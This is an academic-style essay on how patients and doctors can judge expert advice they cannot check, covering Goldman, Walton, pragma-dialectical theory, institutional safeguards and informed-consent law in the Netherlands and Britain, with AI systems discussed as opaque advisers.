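# Institutional safeguards for decisions when one party cannot check the other's reasoning

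## What a layperson cannot check in an expert's advice

An asymmetric consultation is a conversation leading to a decision in which one party has expertise the other lacks. Patients consult doctors, clients consult lawyers, and doctors and officials now consult AI systems. The layperson is the party without the expertise, who has to act on advice without being able to check it. Checking advice means judging whether the reasons given support the conclusion, rather than judging the person or system that gives them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the problem to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

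Societies have mostly dealt with laypeople's inability to check expert advice through laws, guidelines, conventions and procedures that partly replace the layperson's own checking. States license doctors, professional bodies publish guidelines, patients ask for second opinions, and courts award damages for negligent advice. AI systems raise the problem in a new form, because the person who cannot check their advice is often a trained professional.

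In one invented case, a 70-year-old woman has a kind of irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart. A clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Her doctor advises her to take a blood thinner, a drug that makes clots less likely but serious bleeding more likely. The patient is the layperson here. In a second invented case, an AI system recommends that her doctor withhold the drug. He can read the recommendation and perhaps a few lines of justification, but he is the layperson despite his training, because he cannot follow how the system got from her medical record to its output.

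### What lack of expertise takes away

The woman might try to judge the medical reasoning, the adviser, and how much she minds a stroke compared with a bleed. Her lack of expertise impairs her judgment of each very differently.

A patient without medical training cannot assess most of her cardiologist's reasoning. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the expert's field and the novice cannot tell whether it is true. She cannot understand some esoteric statements, and she cannot assess the ones she does understand, such as "at your age the risk of a stroke is higher". Even if she accepted every premise, she would struggle to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion, and she would not know what objections another cardiologist might raise.

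A layperson can still partly judge a medical adviser. She can notice whether he listens, find out where he trained and ask who pays him, but she cannot judge whether he knows enough about clotting.

A patient who cannot check her doctor's medical claims can still judge her own preferences. Popowicz (2021), in *Doctor Knows Best*, points out that patients bring reasons and preferences to a consultation that are not wholly matters of medical knowledge, so a good decision takes more than believing the doctor. Suppose a drug lowers her chance of a stroke by *s* and raises her chance of a serious bleed by *b*, and she minds a stroke *k* times as much as a bleed. Leaving aside cost and inconvenience, the drug is worth taking if *k* × *s* is greater than *b*. Estimating *s* and *b* takes medical knowledge, but she decides *k* herself. If *k* is three, she should accept the drug as long as it causes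 fewer than three serious bleeds for each stroke it prevents.

Advice seldom comes in separate parts. "You should take it" assumes some value of *k*, and a doctor who recently lost a patient to a bleed may be using a different value from the patient they are advising, without either of them noticing. If an AI system simply recommends withholding the drug, the doctor likewise cannot see what trade-off between strokes and bleeds lies behind the recommendation.

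A patient brings evidence the doctor needs as well as preferences. She may know that she fell twice last winter, but not how much it matters. Popowicz describes telling a dermatologist that a new mattress might be causing his rash. The dermatologist replied, "Forget about the mattress," and Popowicz dropped the idea. In his view, a doctor's authority is mainly over how to weigh reasons and evidence, and only indirectly over what to believe. That seems right as a description of what doctors do, but the patient cannot check how the doctor does the weighing.

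### Information, time and the power to decide

Lack of expertise is easy to confuse with other shortages, such as lack of information, that have different remedies. If a patient does not know that blood thinners cause bleeding, her doctor can tell her. But that does not enable her to judge whether the figures he quotes come from patients like her, or whether he has drawn the right conclusion from them.

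Pilgram (2025), in *Shared decision-making and argumentation*, classes short consultations as an external obstacle to reasonable discussion and the gap in medical knowledge as a shortfall in the participants' competence. Both concern what argumentation theorists call higher-order conditions, which must hold before people can follow the rules of a good discussion. A longer appointment removes the external obstacle but leaves most of the gap in competence, because a patient cannot learn a medical specialty in an extra half hour.

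The patient usually already has the power to decide. Pilgram observes that a patient may find the doctor's arguments completely convincing and still refuse the treatment, for example out of fear. But the right to refuse doesn't help the patient judge whether refusing is wise. Similarly, the doctor in the second case may be entirely free to override the AI system and have no idea whether he should.

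These distinctions matter for shared decision-making, in which the doctor provides the evidence, the patient provides her preferences, and they weigh the options together. Pilgram describes this as the accepted ideal for medical decisions today and adds that the best evidence means the best given the patient's own preferences and circumstances. Following earlier work, Engelsma (2023), in *Sharing a medical decision*, divides the process into three stages: an exchange of information, a deliberation about treatments, and the decision itself. Lack of information does harm in the exchange, and lack of power does harm in the decision. Lack of expertise does the most harm in the deliberation, where the patient is supposed to weigh arguments whose strength she cannot judge.

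Engelsma also distinguishes a shared process from a shared decision. A doctor may do all the talking and arguing and still reach a decision the patient fully agrees with, while an exemplary discussion may end in disagreement. The woman's agreement is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the advice, since she can agree wholeheartedly with a bad recommendation.

### The argument from expert opinion

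If a patient takes a drug on her doctor's word, her reasoning is roughly that he is an expert on such matters and says she should take it, so she probably should. This is an argument from expert opinion, which treats a claim as acceptable because an expert asserts it. The conclusion is provisional, and she ought to give it up if a good enough objection turns up.

*On a Razor's Edge* (Walton, 2014) evaluates such arguments with a matching set of six critical questions. Each has a counterpart in the woman's case.

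| Critical question | In the woman's case | What an answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is the source as an expert? | How much does her doctor know about irregular heartbeats and clotting? | An idea of what a competent doctor would know |
| Field: is the claim within the expert's field? | He is a general practitioner. Does this choice call for a cardiologist? | Knowledge of where one specialty stops and another starts |
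| Opinion: what did the expert actually assert? | He reports that a cardiologist favours the drug. Did she favour it outright, or only if the patient's kidneys work well enough? | The cardiologist's letter, and the ability to read it |
| Trustworthiness: is the expert personally reliable? | Does he gain from prescribing this drug? Has he misled patients before? | Facts about payments and past conduct |
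| Consistency: do other experts agree? | Would other cardiologists give the same advice? | Access to several of them, and a way to tell whether they judged independently |
| Backup evidence: does the assertion rest on evidence? | Are there trials of the drug in people of her age and health? | The ability to find trials and appraise them |

Koszowy and Walton separate two similar questions about an expert: the expertise question concerns depth of knowledge, and the trustworthiness question concerns ethical matters such as bias or past lying. A patient who knows no medicine can understand evidence that a drug company paid the expert, provided that somebody makes the payment public, but only people with knowledge of the field can directly measure how deep the expert's knowledge is.

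The six questions also test different parts of the argument. The expertise, field and opinion questions test the premise that an expert in the relevant field actually asserted the claim. The trustworthiness, consistency and evidence questions test the step from "an expert asserts it" to "it is acceptable". Sorting the questions this way, which the pragma-dialectical theory of argumentation makes possible, shows what a satisfactory answer would have to support. It also reveals some gaps in the list. "How credible?" requires an answer in degrees, but the list doesn't specify how much credibility is enough. The evidence question, read literally, concerns only whether evidence exists, so a doctor who cites one poor trial has answered it.

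The woman could read all six questions from a card, but she cannot check the answers herself. If she asks whether there is good evidence for the drug in people of her age, the doctor will say that there is, and his reply is one more expert assertion, open to the same six questions. Without an outside source, every further answer has the same problem. Walton concludes that it is better to question expert opinion critically than to accept or reject it on trust alone. This is good advice, and a doctor who expects questions may well prepare better answers, but the patient still depends on somebody else to judge them.

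A layperson may not even have an explicit argument to question. *Ethos And Authority Argumentation* (2014), a study of how authority works in medical consultations, distinguishes an argument that appeals to authority from the general credit a doctor has as a doctor, which lends weight to everything he says. In one Dutch consultation from the study, a patient asks for a hospital referral to have a cyst removed. The doctor replies that he can do it as well as the hospital because he has removed a dozen of them. The patient may ask him to defend this argument. But a doctor who relies only on his professional standing has made no claim about it and owes no defence. In another consultation, a patient seems surprised that the doctor cannot tell by touch whether he once had a rupture, because the patient thought doctors could feel that "just like that". Patients may misjudge what the expertise can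 achieve as well as who has it.

A doctor using the AI system has to adapt the six questions. He can ask which patients the developers tested it on, whether its output answers the question he has in mind, and who profits from its use. The question about evidence is harder to adapt. Pilgram suggests that argumentation theory might help by reconstructing the arguments behind an opaque system's output, as a kind of rationalisation after the fact. The doctor is well able to examine the medical reasons in such a reconstruction, but he could not tell from it whether those reasons produced the recommendation. A busy doctor may also skip this step and accept the output, a tendency known as automation bias.

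### Goldman on choosing between experts

Together, the two cases give the woman a further problem. Her doctor recommended the drug, an AI system recommends against it, and they cannot both be right. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem. His novice has no opinions in the expert's field, or too little confidence to use them, and cannot become an expert before having to decide. Goldman asks whether such a person can still have good grounds for trusting one adviser over the other.

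The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson relies on experts blindly because she lacks their reasons. Goldman agrees that she lacks them, but cautiously concludes that she may have her own reasons for thinking that one of two experts has better reasons than the other. He lists five sources for these: the arguments the experts exchange, agreement from other experts, other people's appraisals of the experts (including formal credentials), evidence of the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

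The doctor in the second case is not quite a novice in this sense. Experts can assess one another by comparing the other's claims with their own opinions, and he can do this with the AI system over many patients. But if he judges the system only by his own opinion, he will rate it by how often it agrees with him. Only its disagreements could improve how he treats patients, and to learn from them he needs evidence besides his own view.

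Goldman suggests that a novice who cannot follow an argument between two experts can still learn something from how they conduct it. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to, this is some indication that the first has superior expertise, even though the novice cannot assess any of the rebuttals. He concedes that a quick and smooth manner is a poor guide, because coaching can produce it. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine real experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. The difficulty is plainly at least as great with an AI system that can produce fluent replies on demand.

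Agreement among experts looks more solid, and here Goldman supplies some mathematics. Let H be the claim that the woman should take the drug, and let X and Y be two doctors who both endorse it. How far their agreement should move her depends on how much likelier it is if H is true than if H is false. This ratio is the product of two factors:

P(X endorses H | H true) / P(X endorses H | H false)

× P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, H true) / P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, H false)

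The first line is what she learns from X alone, and the second is what Y adds. Suppose, for illustration, that each doctor recommends the drug to 80% of the patients who should have it and to 20% of those who should not. The first factor is then 4, and a patient who started at even odds should now be 80% confident. If Y reaches his view independently, the second factor is also 4, the product is 16, and her confidence should rise to about 94%. If Y repeats whatever X says, the second factor is 1 and she should stay at 80%. Y's agreement also adds nothing if he follows X only four times in ten but is as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right. Goldman concludes that agreement among more experts adds evidence only so far as they are at least partly independent of each other, given the truth of the matter.

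Levy thinks the woman could not establish that. Scientists constantly rely on each other, mostly properly, and it takes detailed knowledge of a field to tell when they do so too much. Two cardiologists with the same teachers and textbooks are not fully independent, and it takes knowledge of cardiology to judge how much their agreement should count. Credentials raise a similar problem. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, in which established experts certify that a newcomer has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. Levy objects that a novice would then have to work out which certifiers deserve trust, which is the original problem again.

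An expert's interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Part of this gap could come from companies choosing to fund analyses of their more promising drugs, and a patient cannot tell from it which analyses are wrong. Goldman worries more about bias across a whole profession, because the novice would then have no unbiased expert to compare with the others.

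He puts most hope in track records. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse on a given date, but anyone can check the prediction when the day comes. A person with no medical training can often see that a treatment worked. Novices can conclude that someone who is repeatedly right about such things must have some special competence, even if they lack it themselves. Levy replies that a car owner can tell that the new brake pads a mechanic fitted work, but not that the old ones needed replacing.

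The woman can learn almost nothing about her doctor's judgement, or the AI system's, from her own experience of the blood thinner. If she takes it and has no stroke, she will never know whether she would have had one without it. If she bleeds, the advice may still have been right. Testing such advice requires comparing large numbers of patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not, which no patient can do for herself.

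Levy argues from difficulties like these that a layperson who seriously tries to apply Goldman's tests is much like an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who pronounces on questions outside his own field, but is less well equipped. Other people have good reason to discount what a trespasser says. Levy accepts that people use the tests and that the tests pick out relevant features, but he says they only extend trust from sources a person already trusts to new ones, so they help those whose existing trust is well placed. His main examples, however, are public controversies over climate change and Covid-19, in some of which well-funded parties have set out to imitate expertise. A patient choosing between two licensed doctors seldom faces anything like that. She may only need to extend trust from a sound licensing system to an unfamiliar doctor, and her choice then depends on the licensing system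 being sound.

Goldman allows that once a few experts have proved themselves by their results, it is reasonable to give some credit to the people they train and to their opinion of colleagues. He calls his conclusion mixed and ends by asking what kinds of education and intermediaries might give novices better grounds for trust. *Asymmetry in the dialogue between expert and non expert* (1998) starts from the dialogue itself and reaches a compatible view, that discussion between people of unequal expertise takes place under crucially different conditions and therefore needs different rules. Licensing boards, guideline panels and courts could serve as intermediaries, and they already impose rules on one side of the conversation. They can inspect training, compile results, compel disclosure of payments and read the trials. It is not settled whether an institution can answer the critical questions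 on the layperson's behalf, or whether it can do so when the adviser is an AI system.

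## The argument that professional rules can make up for missing expertise

Professional rules might do some of the checking that a patient cannot do. Francisca Snoeck Henkemans and Jean Wagemans, argumentation theorists at the University of Amsterdam, took up this idea in *The reasonableness of argumentation from expert opinion in medical discussions* (2012). They examined how far Dutch laws, guidelines and professional conventions improve shared decision-making when a doctor relies on an argument from expert opinion. Snoeck Henkemans and Wagemans (2015), in *Reasonableness in context*, then set out a test for telling whether an institution's rule helps a discussion or merely serves some other purpose. Together the two papers suggest this argument:

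1. A decision is reasonable if the people making it have critically tested the case for it.
2. Critical testing takes abilities that a patient usually lacks.
3. A convention that compensates for a missing ability furthers the testing.
4. So a decision made under such a convention can be reasonable even though the patient did not test the case herself.

The conclusion goes further than the 2015 paper. In that paper, Snoeck Henkemans and Wagemans claim that a move in a discussion may still be reasonable if it follows a compensating convention instead of the general rules. A move is a single contribution, such as a doctor's explanation or a patient's question. The woman with the irregular heartbeat has to decide about a blood thinner, and her decision can go wrong even if every move leading to it was reasonable.

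### The critical discussion and its conditions

Both papers belong to pragma-dialectics, a theory of argumentation that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed. Its central idea is the critical discussion, an ideal exchange in which two parties settle a disagreement by having one defend a standpoint while the other tests it with doubts or objections. If the doctor recommends the drug and the woman hesitates, he is the defender and she is the tester, even if she has no rival opinion.

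Van Eemeren and Grootendorst drew up ten rules for the parties and call any breach a fallacy. The freedom rule forbids the parties to stop each other from advancing or questioning standpoints. The burden-of-proof rule requires anyone who advances a standpoint to defend it if asked. The starting-point rule forbids falsely presenting something as already agreed. The argument-scheme rule requires people to choose suitable kinds of argument and apply them correctly, and the critical questions about expert opinion fall under this rule.

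Pilgram and Snoeck Henkemans (2018), in *A pragma-dialectical perspective on obstacles to shared decision-making*, found breaches of these rules in consultations that medical researchers had documented. In one, a mother asked why her son, who had Crohn's disease, needed another endoscopy when a scan had already shown the inflammation. The doctor finally told her that his clinic performed one on every adolescent with suspected Crohn's, "unless you want to find another clinic". This threat broke the freedom rule. In another, doctors told a woman with pancreatic cancer that she would be "going for the big one", a nine-hour operation, if the cancer had not spread. Pilgram and Snoeck Henkemans count this as a breach of the starting-point rule, because the doctors took her "okay" as agreement when she may only have meant that she was listening.

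The woman with the irregular heartbeat cannot test what her doctor says, even if he follows all ten rules. Pragma-dialecticians call the rules first-order conditions for a reasonable discussion. Higher-order conditions make it possible to follow the rules. Second-order conditions concern the parties' attitudes, their skill in arguing, their competence in the subject and whether they have a stake in the outcome. Third-order conditions concern time and power relations. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst tentatively add fourth-order conditions for communication in general, which an unconscious patient cannot meet.

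A lack of medical knowledge therefore leaves a second-order condition unmet. According to van Eemeren, Garssen and Labrie, assessing a doctor's argument means judging whether its premises are acceptable, its reasoning is valid and the relevant critical questions have satisfactory answers. The woman can do little of this for the medical part of the case.

The argument also needs a link between good discussions and good decisions. Pilgram and Snoeck Henkemans grant that shared decision-making and critical discussion have different goals, but they regard discussion as a means to a well-founded decision, which doctor and patient can reach if they reasonably discuss which treatment is best. However, a patient has the right to refuse a treatment even when the case for it has convinced her. A critical discussion includes no such right, and Pilgram would count the refusal there as a fallacy. Pragma-dialectics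 thus offers a standard for judging how well two people have tested the medical case, and leaves the final choice to the patient.

### When a convention repairs a discussion

Courts, parliaments and hospitals have rules that differ from van Eemeren and Grootendorst's ten. This is awkward for a theory whose rules apply everywhere. Snoeck Henkemans and Wagemans respond by distinguishing two kinds of convention. Some change people's rights or duties and have the form "X should do Y". Others only supply a criterion for applying a rule, in the form "X counts as Y in context Z".

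In ordinary conversation, attacking a view that an opponent never expressed is a straw man. At Prime Minister's Question Time in the British House of Commons, however, a member of parliament may have to answer for her party's central positions, so an attack on the party's manifesto can be a fair attack on her. She still has to defend only the views she is committed to, but the conventions of Question Time determine which views those are.

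Medical qualifications can work in the same way. An appeal to authority is sound only if the person cited really has the authority they claim. In *A Doctor's Argumentation By Authority As A Strategic Manoeuvre*, Pilgram (2010) proposes making this condition specific to consultations by referring to the qualifications a doctor must obtain before practising. A licence then settles who counts as a medical authority without changing what anyone has to do in the discussion.

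A convention that changes duties must pass a stricter test if it conflicts with the general rules. Snoeck Henkemans and Wagemans ask whether the change makes up for an unmet higher-order condition. If it does, people who follow the convention may still be arguing reasonably, because the change helps them settle the disagreement on its merits. If it only serves another of the institution's aims, the general rule prevails.

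The doctor's extra burden of proof makes up for the patient's missing expertise. A critical discussion presupposes competence in the subject, which the patient usually doesn't have. Under the general rule, the doctor would have to defend his advice only if the patient asked. Snoeck Henkemans and Wagemans draw on *Institutional constraints on strategic maneuvering in shared medical decision-making* (Snoeck Henkemans and Mohammed, 2012), which holds that a doctor should ideally present all the available treatments unprompted, with the evidence for and against each. Consent law makes part of this ideal a legal duty.

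Time limits on appeals in civil cases do not make up for missing expertise. In a critical discussion, either party can reopen the question at any time, and the winner then has to defend the result again. Courts, however, stop accepting appeals after a set period, because otherwise the winning side could never be sure of its rights. The deadline doesn't make anyone better able to argue, and it shuts out some criticism that might have been correct. Snoeck Henkemans and Wagemans accept that legal certainty justifies the deadline from a legal point of view, but in their terms such limits allow only "optimal" testing within the constraints of the institution, which falls short of "maximal" testing.

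The repair test helps identify rules that have nothing to do with better reasoning. But it considers only a convention's purpose, and a convention with an excellent purpose may have no effect. The test also doesn't apply to conventions that only supply criteria, unless they conflict with a general rule. For example, a state that licensed anyone who paid a fee would still be supplying a criterion for who counts as a doctor. Van Eemeren requires that specific criteria be a "well-adapted" version of the general ones, which presumably excludes such a licence. Snoeck Henkemans and Wagemans quote him on this but give no method for telling a well-adapted criterion from a poor one.

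The doctor's burden of proof is also fairly easy to justify, since it adds to his duties without taking any right away from the patient. It makes up for the questions she doesn't know enough to ask, because he must mention a second drug even if she has never heard of it. It helps much less with her inability to judge his answers. If he lists three drugs and cites a trial for each, she has more claims to check but is hardly better able to check them. A doctor who receives a recommendation from an AI system could do more with such a list, because he can appraise a trial, but the developer or the hospital would have to be responsible for supplying it.

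Licences, guidelines and second opinions go further, because through them somebody else tests all or part of the case. They make up for missing expertise only if testing by an outsider, perhaps years before the consultation, can replace testing by one of the two parties. It is not obvious that pragma-dialecticians can allow this, because they make the acceptability of a standpoint depend on the parties and what they already agree on. The woman might accept as a starting point that a competent panel has examined the drug. That is a legitimate move in a critical discussion, but her decision is then only as good as her grounds for trusting the panel.

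Wagemans (2020) later took a stricter view in *Institutionalized argumentative reasonableness*, a draft commentary on another scholar's paper, writing that an evaluator can never make an exception to the general rules just because an institution prescribes a move. His examples are the appeal deadline and, surprisingly, the doctor's burden of proof, which had passed the repair test five years earlier. He accepts that a move can be a fallacy by one standard and proper by another. In his view, the critical discussion is an idealised philosophical or scientific debate, where people may return to a question forever, while a court or clinic has other aims.

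On this reading, pragma-dialectics gives less support to the idea that a convention can replace testing. The reading is still compatible with the doctor's extra burden, because giving reasons before anyone asks doesn't break a rule about giving them on request. A convention that let the doctor answer a request for reasons with only "that is the guideline" would break that rule.

### Matching safeguards to the critical questions

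In their 2012 paper, Snoeck Henkemans and Wagemans relate the safeguards to the critical questions about expert opinion. The abstract mentions this analysis but does not list which safeguard goes with which question. The table is therefore a reconstruction, and it uses familiar kinds of safeguard rather than particular Dutch laws. It also applies the 2015 distinction between criteria and duties.

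| Critical question | Safeguard that might answer it | How the safeguard works | What the patient still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Medical licence | Criterion for who counts as a doctor | The examiners set a high enough standard |
| Field | Specialist registration | Criterion for who counts as an expert on a given condition | The boundaries between specialties suit her case |
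| Opinion | Duty to give options and reasons | Duty to state a view and the grounds for it | The explanation is complete |
| Trustworthiness | Disclosure of payments, professional discipline and liability | Duties to reveal interests and answer for misconduct | Somebody notices when a doctor breaks the rules |
| Consistency | Second opinion | Opportunity to consult another expert | The second doctor judged independently |
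| Backup evidence | Clinical guideline | Mainly a criterion for what counts as adequate evidence | The panel read the evidence well, and it applies to her |

Some safeguards help answer more than one question. For example, a guideline gives some indication of whether experts agree, as well as of what the evidence shows, because a panel has to agree on its recommendations.

The pairs are only approximate. A licence and a specialist registration concern the doctor and were in place before he met the woman. A guideline concerns people with her condition in general. An honest, licensed cardiologist may therefore follow a good guideline and still overlook her poor kidneys. A second opinion could catch the mistake before she takes the drug, whereas liability usually applies after something has gone wrong. The safeguards are weakest when the doctor applies general knowledge to this patient, which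 is also the step she is least able to check.

None of the six questions is about how much the woman minds a bleed compared with a stroke. Pilgram mentions that the doctor has a separate duty to clarify which of the patient's preferences and considerations help to decide between the options. The rules of a critical discussion don't include this duty, but it is useful because a patient who can judge her own preferences may not know which of them matter for the choice.

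### Sound and unsound appeals to a doctor's authority

Safeguards give a doctor some right to say "trust me", and Pilgram's 2010 paper helps show how far that right extends. Pilgram distinguishes an argument by authority, in which speakers cite themselves, from an argument from authority, in which they cite someone else. In a Dutch consultation, the parents of a small boy with asthma worry about his diet, but the paediatrician sees no need to change it. When the mother says that people tell her different things, he suggests she tell them she has been to the paediatrician. He adds that he has studied for it and that the boy is growing perfectly.

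Pilgram thinks the mother doubts both the advice and the doctor's professional ability, so it makes sense for the doctor to combine an appeal to his training with another argument. She can also partly check the growth argument, since she can see that her son is getting bigger.

Following van Eemeren, Pilgram lists five conditions for a sound appeal to authority:

- The person cited really has the authority he professes.
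- The subject falls within his expertise.
- The parties recognise his authority as pertinent to the issue.
- The speaker cites him correctly, at a point where this is relevant.
- The parties agree in principle to refer to authority in the discussion.

Institutions can help meet the conditions about professed authority and subject, but the patient herself has to agree to accept the doctor's word as final. Pilgram suggests that she acknowledges the doctor's authority on medical knowledge by asking for a consultation. This seems right, but she can ask for advice without agreeing to let the answer settle the matter.

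Unlike Walton's six questions, the list does not cover evidence or agreement with other experts. A licensed paediatrician who speaks within his field could meet all five conditions while giving an opinion that most of his colleagues reject.

Pilgram continued this work in *Reasonableness of a doctor's argument by authority* (2012), which treats the same kind of argument as sound or fallacious depending on the conditions. The dissertation *A doctor's argument by authority* (2015) distinguishes the conditions under which such an argument is reasonable from those under which people perceive it as effective. This distinction also matters for judging safeguards, since a framed diploma may reassure a patient even if the doctor's training was poor.

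Following Walton, Bigi (2010) adds in *Institutional Constraints On The (Un)Sound Use Of The Argument From Expert Opinion* that a doctor's appeal to his own authority is a fallacy if it stops the patient from asking the critical questions. The danger is greatest when cognitive authority, which comes from knowledge, blurs into administrative authority, which comes from a social role. Only the doctor's knowledge gives the patient a reason to believe him, but his role allows him to steer the conversation.

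Bigi studied consultations from 2004 and 2005 in the hypertension division of a Milan hospital. In one, a patient on light treatment says people have told her that her high blood pressure is risky. The doctor replies that her numbers are "not so terrible". She begins to mention another doctor, and he interrupts to tell her not to panic. He may be right about her blood pressure, but his interruption stopped her from raising a disagreement between experts, which is one of the six critical questions.

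A doctor in another consultation does better. His patient has stopped taking low-dose aspirin and has read in the leaflets for her blood pressure drugs that she should avoid its active ingredient. He tells her that controlled trials have found a protective effect when patients combine the two, and adds that his answer would be different if she had certain conditions, such as an ulcer. Bigi considers this appeal sound because controlled trials are a reliable method, but notes that it may not persuade a patient who doesn't know what they are. The doctor also shifts the burden of proof to the researchers, which makes it even harder for the patient to assess the expertise behind his advice.

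Bigi finds a similar gain and loss in how health systems select doctors. Other experts judge a doctor by relevant criteria that patients generally do not know, and a hospital then hires according to local needs. This gives a patient a better chance of meeting a real expert. However, she knows nothing about the long selection process that came before, so its result is extremely difficult for her to verify. If Bigi is right about blocking, she keeps the right to ask a critical question even if an institution has answered it on her behalf, and a good selection process doesn't entitle the doctor to dismiss it.

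### Objections to the argument

Pragma-dialecticians may seem to disagree about whether compensation works at all. Pilgram writes in a 2025 article that changing the content of the decision-making process cannot overcome short consultations or a patient's lack of medical knowledge. According to Pilgram, only adapting the circumstances can, such as by offering longer consultations or decision aids that set out the patient's options. Taken literally, this would make the doctor's extra burden of proof the wrong sort of remedy, since it changes what he says during the discussion.

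The 2018 paper by Pilgram and Snoeck Henkemans is broader and doesn't conflict with the repair test. They write that an unmet higher-order condition calls for either compensation or a change of circumstances. One of their examples of compensation is a division of labour in which the doctor has to prove what the risks and benefits are and the patient weighs them by her own values. Their examples of changing the circumstances are educating patients and giving them decision aids. Pilgram and Snoeck Henkemans also cite the study of Dutch safeguards as work on compensation.

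Even in the 2025 article, Pilgram endorses the doctor's extra burden, and so has not given up on compensation. The most natural reading is that only a change of circumstances removes an obstacle, while compensation limits the harm it does. A decision aid that gives the number of strokes and bleeds per thousand patients helps the woman apply her own preferences. She still can't tell whether the numbers are right, and she needs compensation for that as much as before.

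A more practical worry is that doctors may not follow the rules. In an interview that Pilgram and Snoeck Henkemans discuss, a patient with pancreatic cancer says that the option of refusing chemotherapy never came up. They also mention doctors who describe side effects only after the final decision. These cases don't show how common such failures are, but they do show why patients cannot be the ones to enforce the rules. Patients typically know too little medicine to tell when a doctor's argument is incomplete, as Pilgram and Snoeck Henkemans observe, and that lack of knowledge is also what justifies the doctor's duty.

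A defender could reply that the argument covers only decisions made under rules that doctors follow. That keeps the argument valid, but it offers little reassurance to a patient who can't tell whether her own doctor follows the rules. It would help her more if courts, inspectors or colleagues enforced them.

Enforcement won't stop every misuse, because a doctor can also use a safeguard to end a discussion. Pilgram and Snoeck Henkemans describe doctors who present a treatment as already settled by "the guideline", or who say "we" are in favour of it. A patient who disagrees would then seem to be arguing with the whole profession, and the doctor can avoid giving his reasons. This may keep her from asking about the evidence, even when the guideline could have answered her question.

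If the woman can't judge her doctor, she can hardly judge the board that licensed him or the panel that wrote his guideline. Levy made the same complaint about credentials. Rules don't remove this problem, but they reduce it because more competent people can examine them. A doctor's reasoning in one consultation usually reaches only the patient, while a published rule applies to thousands of patients, so it is worth the time of other experts, journalists and courts to check it. She still depends on them to do so.

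Rule-makers also have aims besides good reasoning. Bigi reports that the Italian health service tells doctors which drugs it covers and which tests to keep to a minimum. This affects treatment decisions, and patients may not know about it. An instruction to order fewer tests to save money would fail the repair test, for much the same reason as the appeal deadline. Saving money may be a good aim, but it doesn't compensate for anything the patient lacks. Applying the test also requires knowing why the rule exists. If a guideline recommends the cheaper of two blood thinners, the woman can't tell whether the panel chose it because of bleeding risk or cost.

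The most serious objection is that a reasonable procedure can reach a false conclusion. Pilgram acknowledges that pragma-dialectics is not a theory of knowledge. Two people who believe that vaccines cause autism can agree that everyone should refuse vaccination without breaking any rule of critical discussion. Pilgram considers this unlikely in practice, because doctors are trained in medical evidence and will presumably not agree to dubious treatments. That is probably true of most doctors, but the protection then comes from their training, not from the rules. Pilgram adds that the theory cannot supply the pros and cons of a treatment or determine when the parties have covered the main ones, which are questions for medicine. Whether a doctor has met the extra burden of proof is therefore partly a medical question.

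A safeguard can't fairly be expected never to fail, since expert reasoning fails too. But the woman wants to avoid a stroke without bleeding, and for her a safeguard is worth having only if it makes good advice more likely. Goldman's ratio for agreement between experts also applies here. Suppose, for illustration, that a guideline supports nine in ten of the treatments that are right for a patient like her and three in ten of those that are wrong. Its support then triples the odds that the advice is right, which raises a 50% probability to 75%. If it supports nine in ten of both, the probability stays at 50%, however carefully her doctor explains the guideline and however freely she may question him. These figures have to come from evidence about how doctors, panels and second advisers actually perform, not from the theory of argumentation.

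## The duty to give options and reasons

Under Dutch and British law, a doctor needs an adult patient's consent before treating her, and must first explain the proposed treatment, its risks and the alternatives. This requirement, called informed consent, turns part of the doctor's extra burden of proof into a duty that courts can enforce.

### What a doctor has to disclose

The Netherlands wrote the duty into its Civil Code in 1995. According to Stolker and Slabbers in *The Netherlands*, the doctor should tell the patient about the nature and purpose of the treatment, its likely consequences and risks, other possible treatments, and the outlook for her health. A doctor who treats her without valid consent commits a medical error even if he performs the treatment correctly.

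A doctor doesn't have to mention every risk, but should say more if a risk is likely or serious, if the treatment is experimental, or if the patient could do without the treatment. When Stolker and Slabbers wrote, Dutch law had not settled whether disclosure should depend on what a reasonable person needs to know or on what the particular patient does. The usual standard was what a reasonably competent practitioner would have said, which largely left the profession to decide how much to disclose.

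An amendment to Dutch law (Staatsblad, 2019) took effect in January 2020 and moved the law towards shared decision-making. The doctor must now explain treatments that other providers carry out, how soon each treatment could start and how long it would take. He must also find out about the patient's situation and needs and invite her to ask questions. Without the duty to mention other providers' treatments, a patient whose hospital offers only surgery might never learn, or know to ask, that another hospital treats the same condition with drugs.

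British courts long applied the Bolam test to disclosure. Under this test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts his conduct as proper. A doctor could therefore keep quiet about a risk if enough colleagues would have done the same. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ended the use of the test for advice about risks.

Mrs Montgomery had diabetes, and women with diabetes tend to have larger babies. This gave her a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders are too broad to follow the head out. It can injure the mother and, much less often, the baby. She told her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, more than once that she was anxious about a vaginal delivery. Dr McLellan did not mention shoulder dystocia or discuss a caesarean section, and the baby was injured at birth.

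The court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risks of the recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The second half of the test comes from an Australian case about a patient who was already blind in one eye, so a small risk of losing sight in the other mattered far more to her than it would to most people.

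The judges added that percentages alone cannot show whether a risk is material. A doctor advising on the blood thinner can estimate the added chance of a bleed, but whether that risk would affect the woman's decision also depends on *k*, how many times worse she considers a stroke than a bleed.

*Montgomery* also separates two questions that the Bolam test had treated as one. The risks of an operation are a medical matter, but whether the patient should be told about them concerns her right to decide, and the court reserved that question for judges. The court recognized that doctors might disclose different amounts simply because they respected their patients to different degrees, and all of them would have passed the Bolam test.

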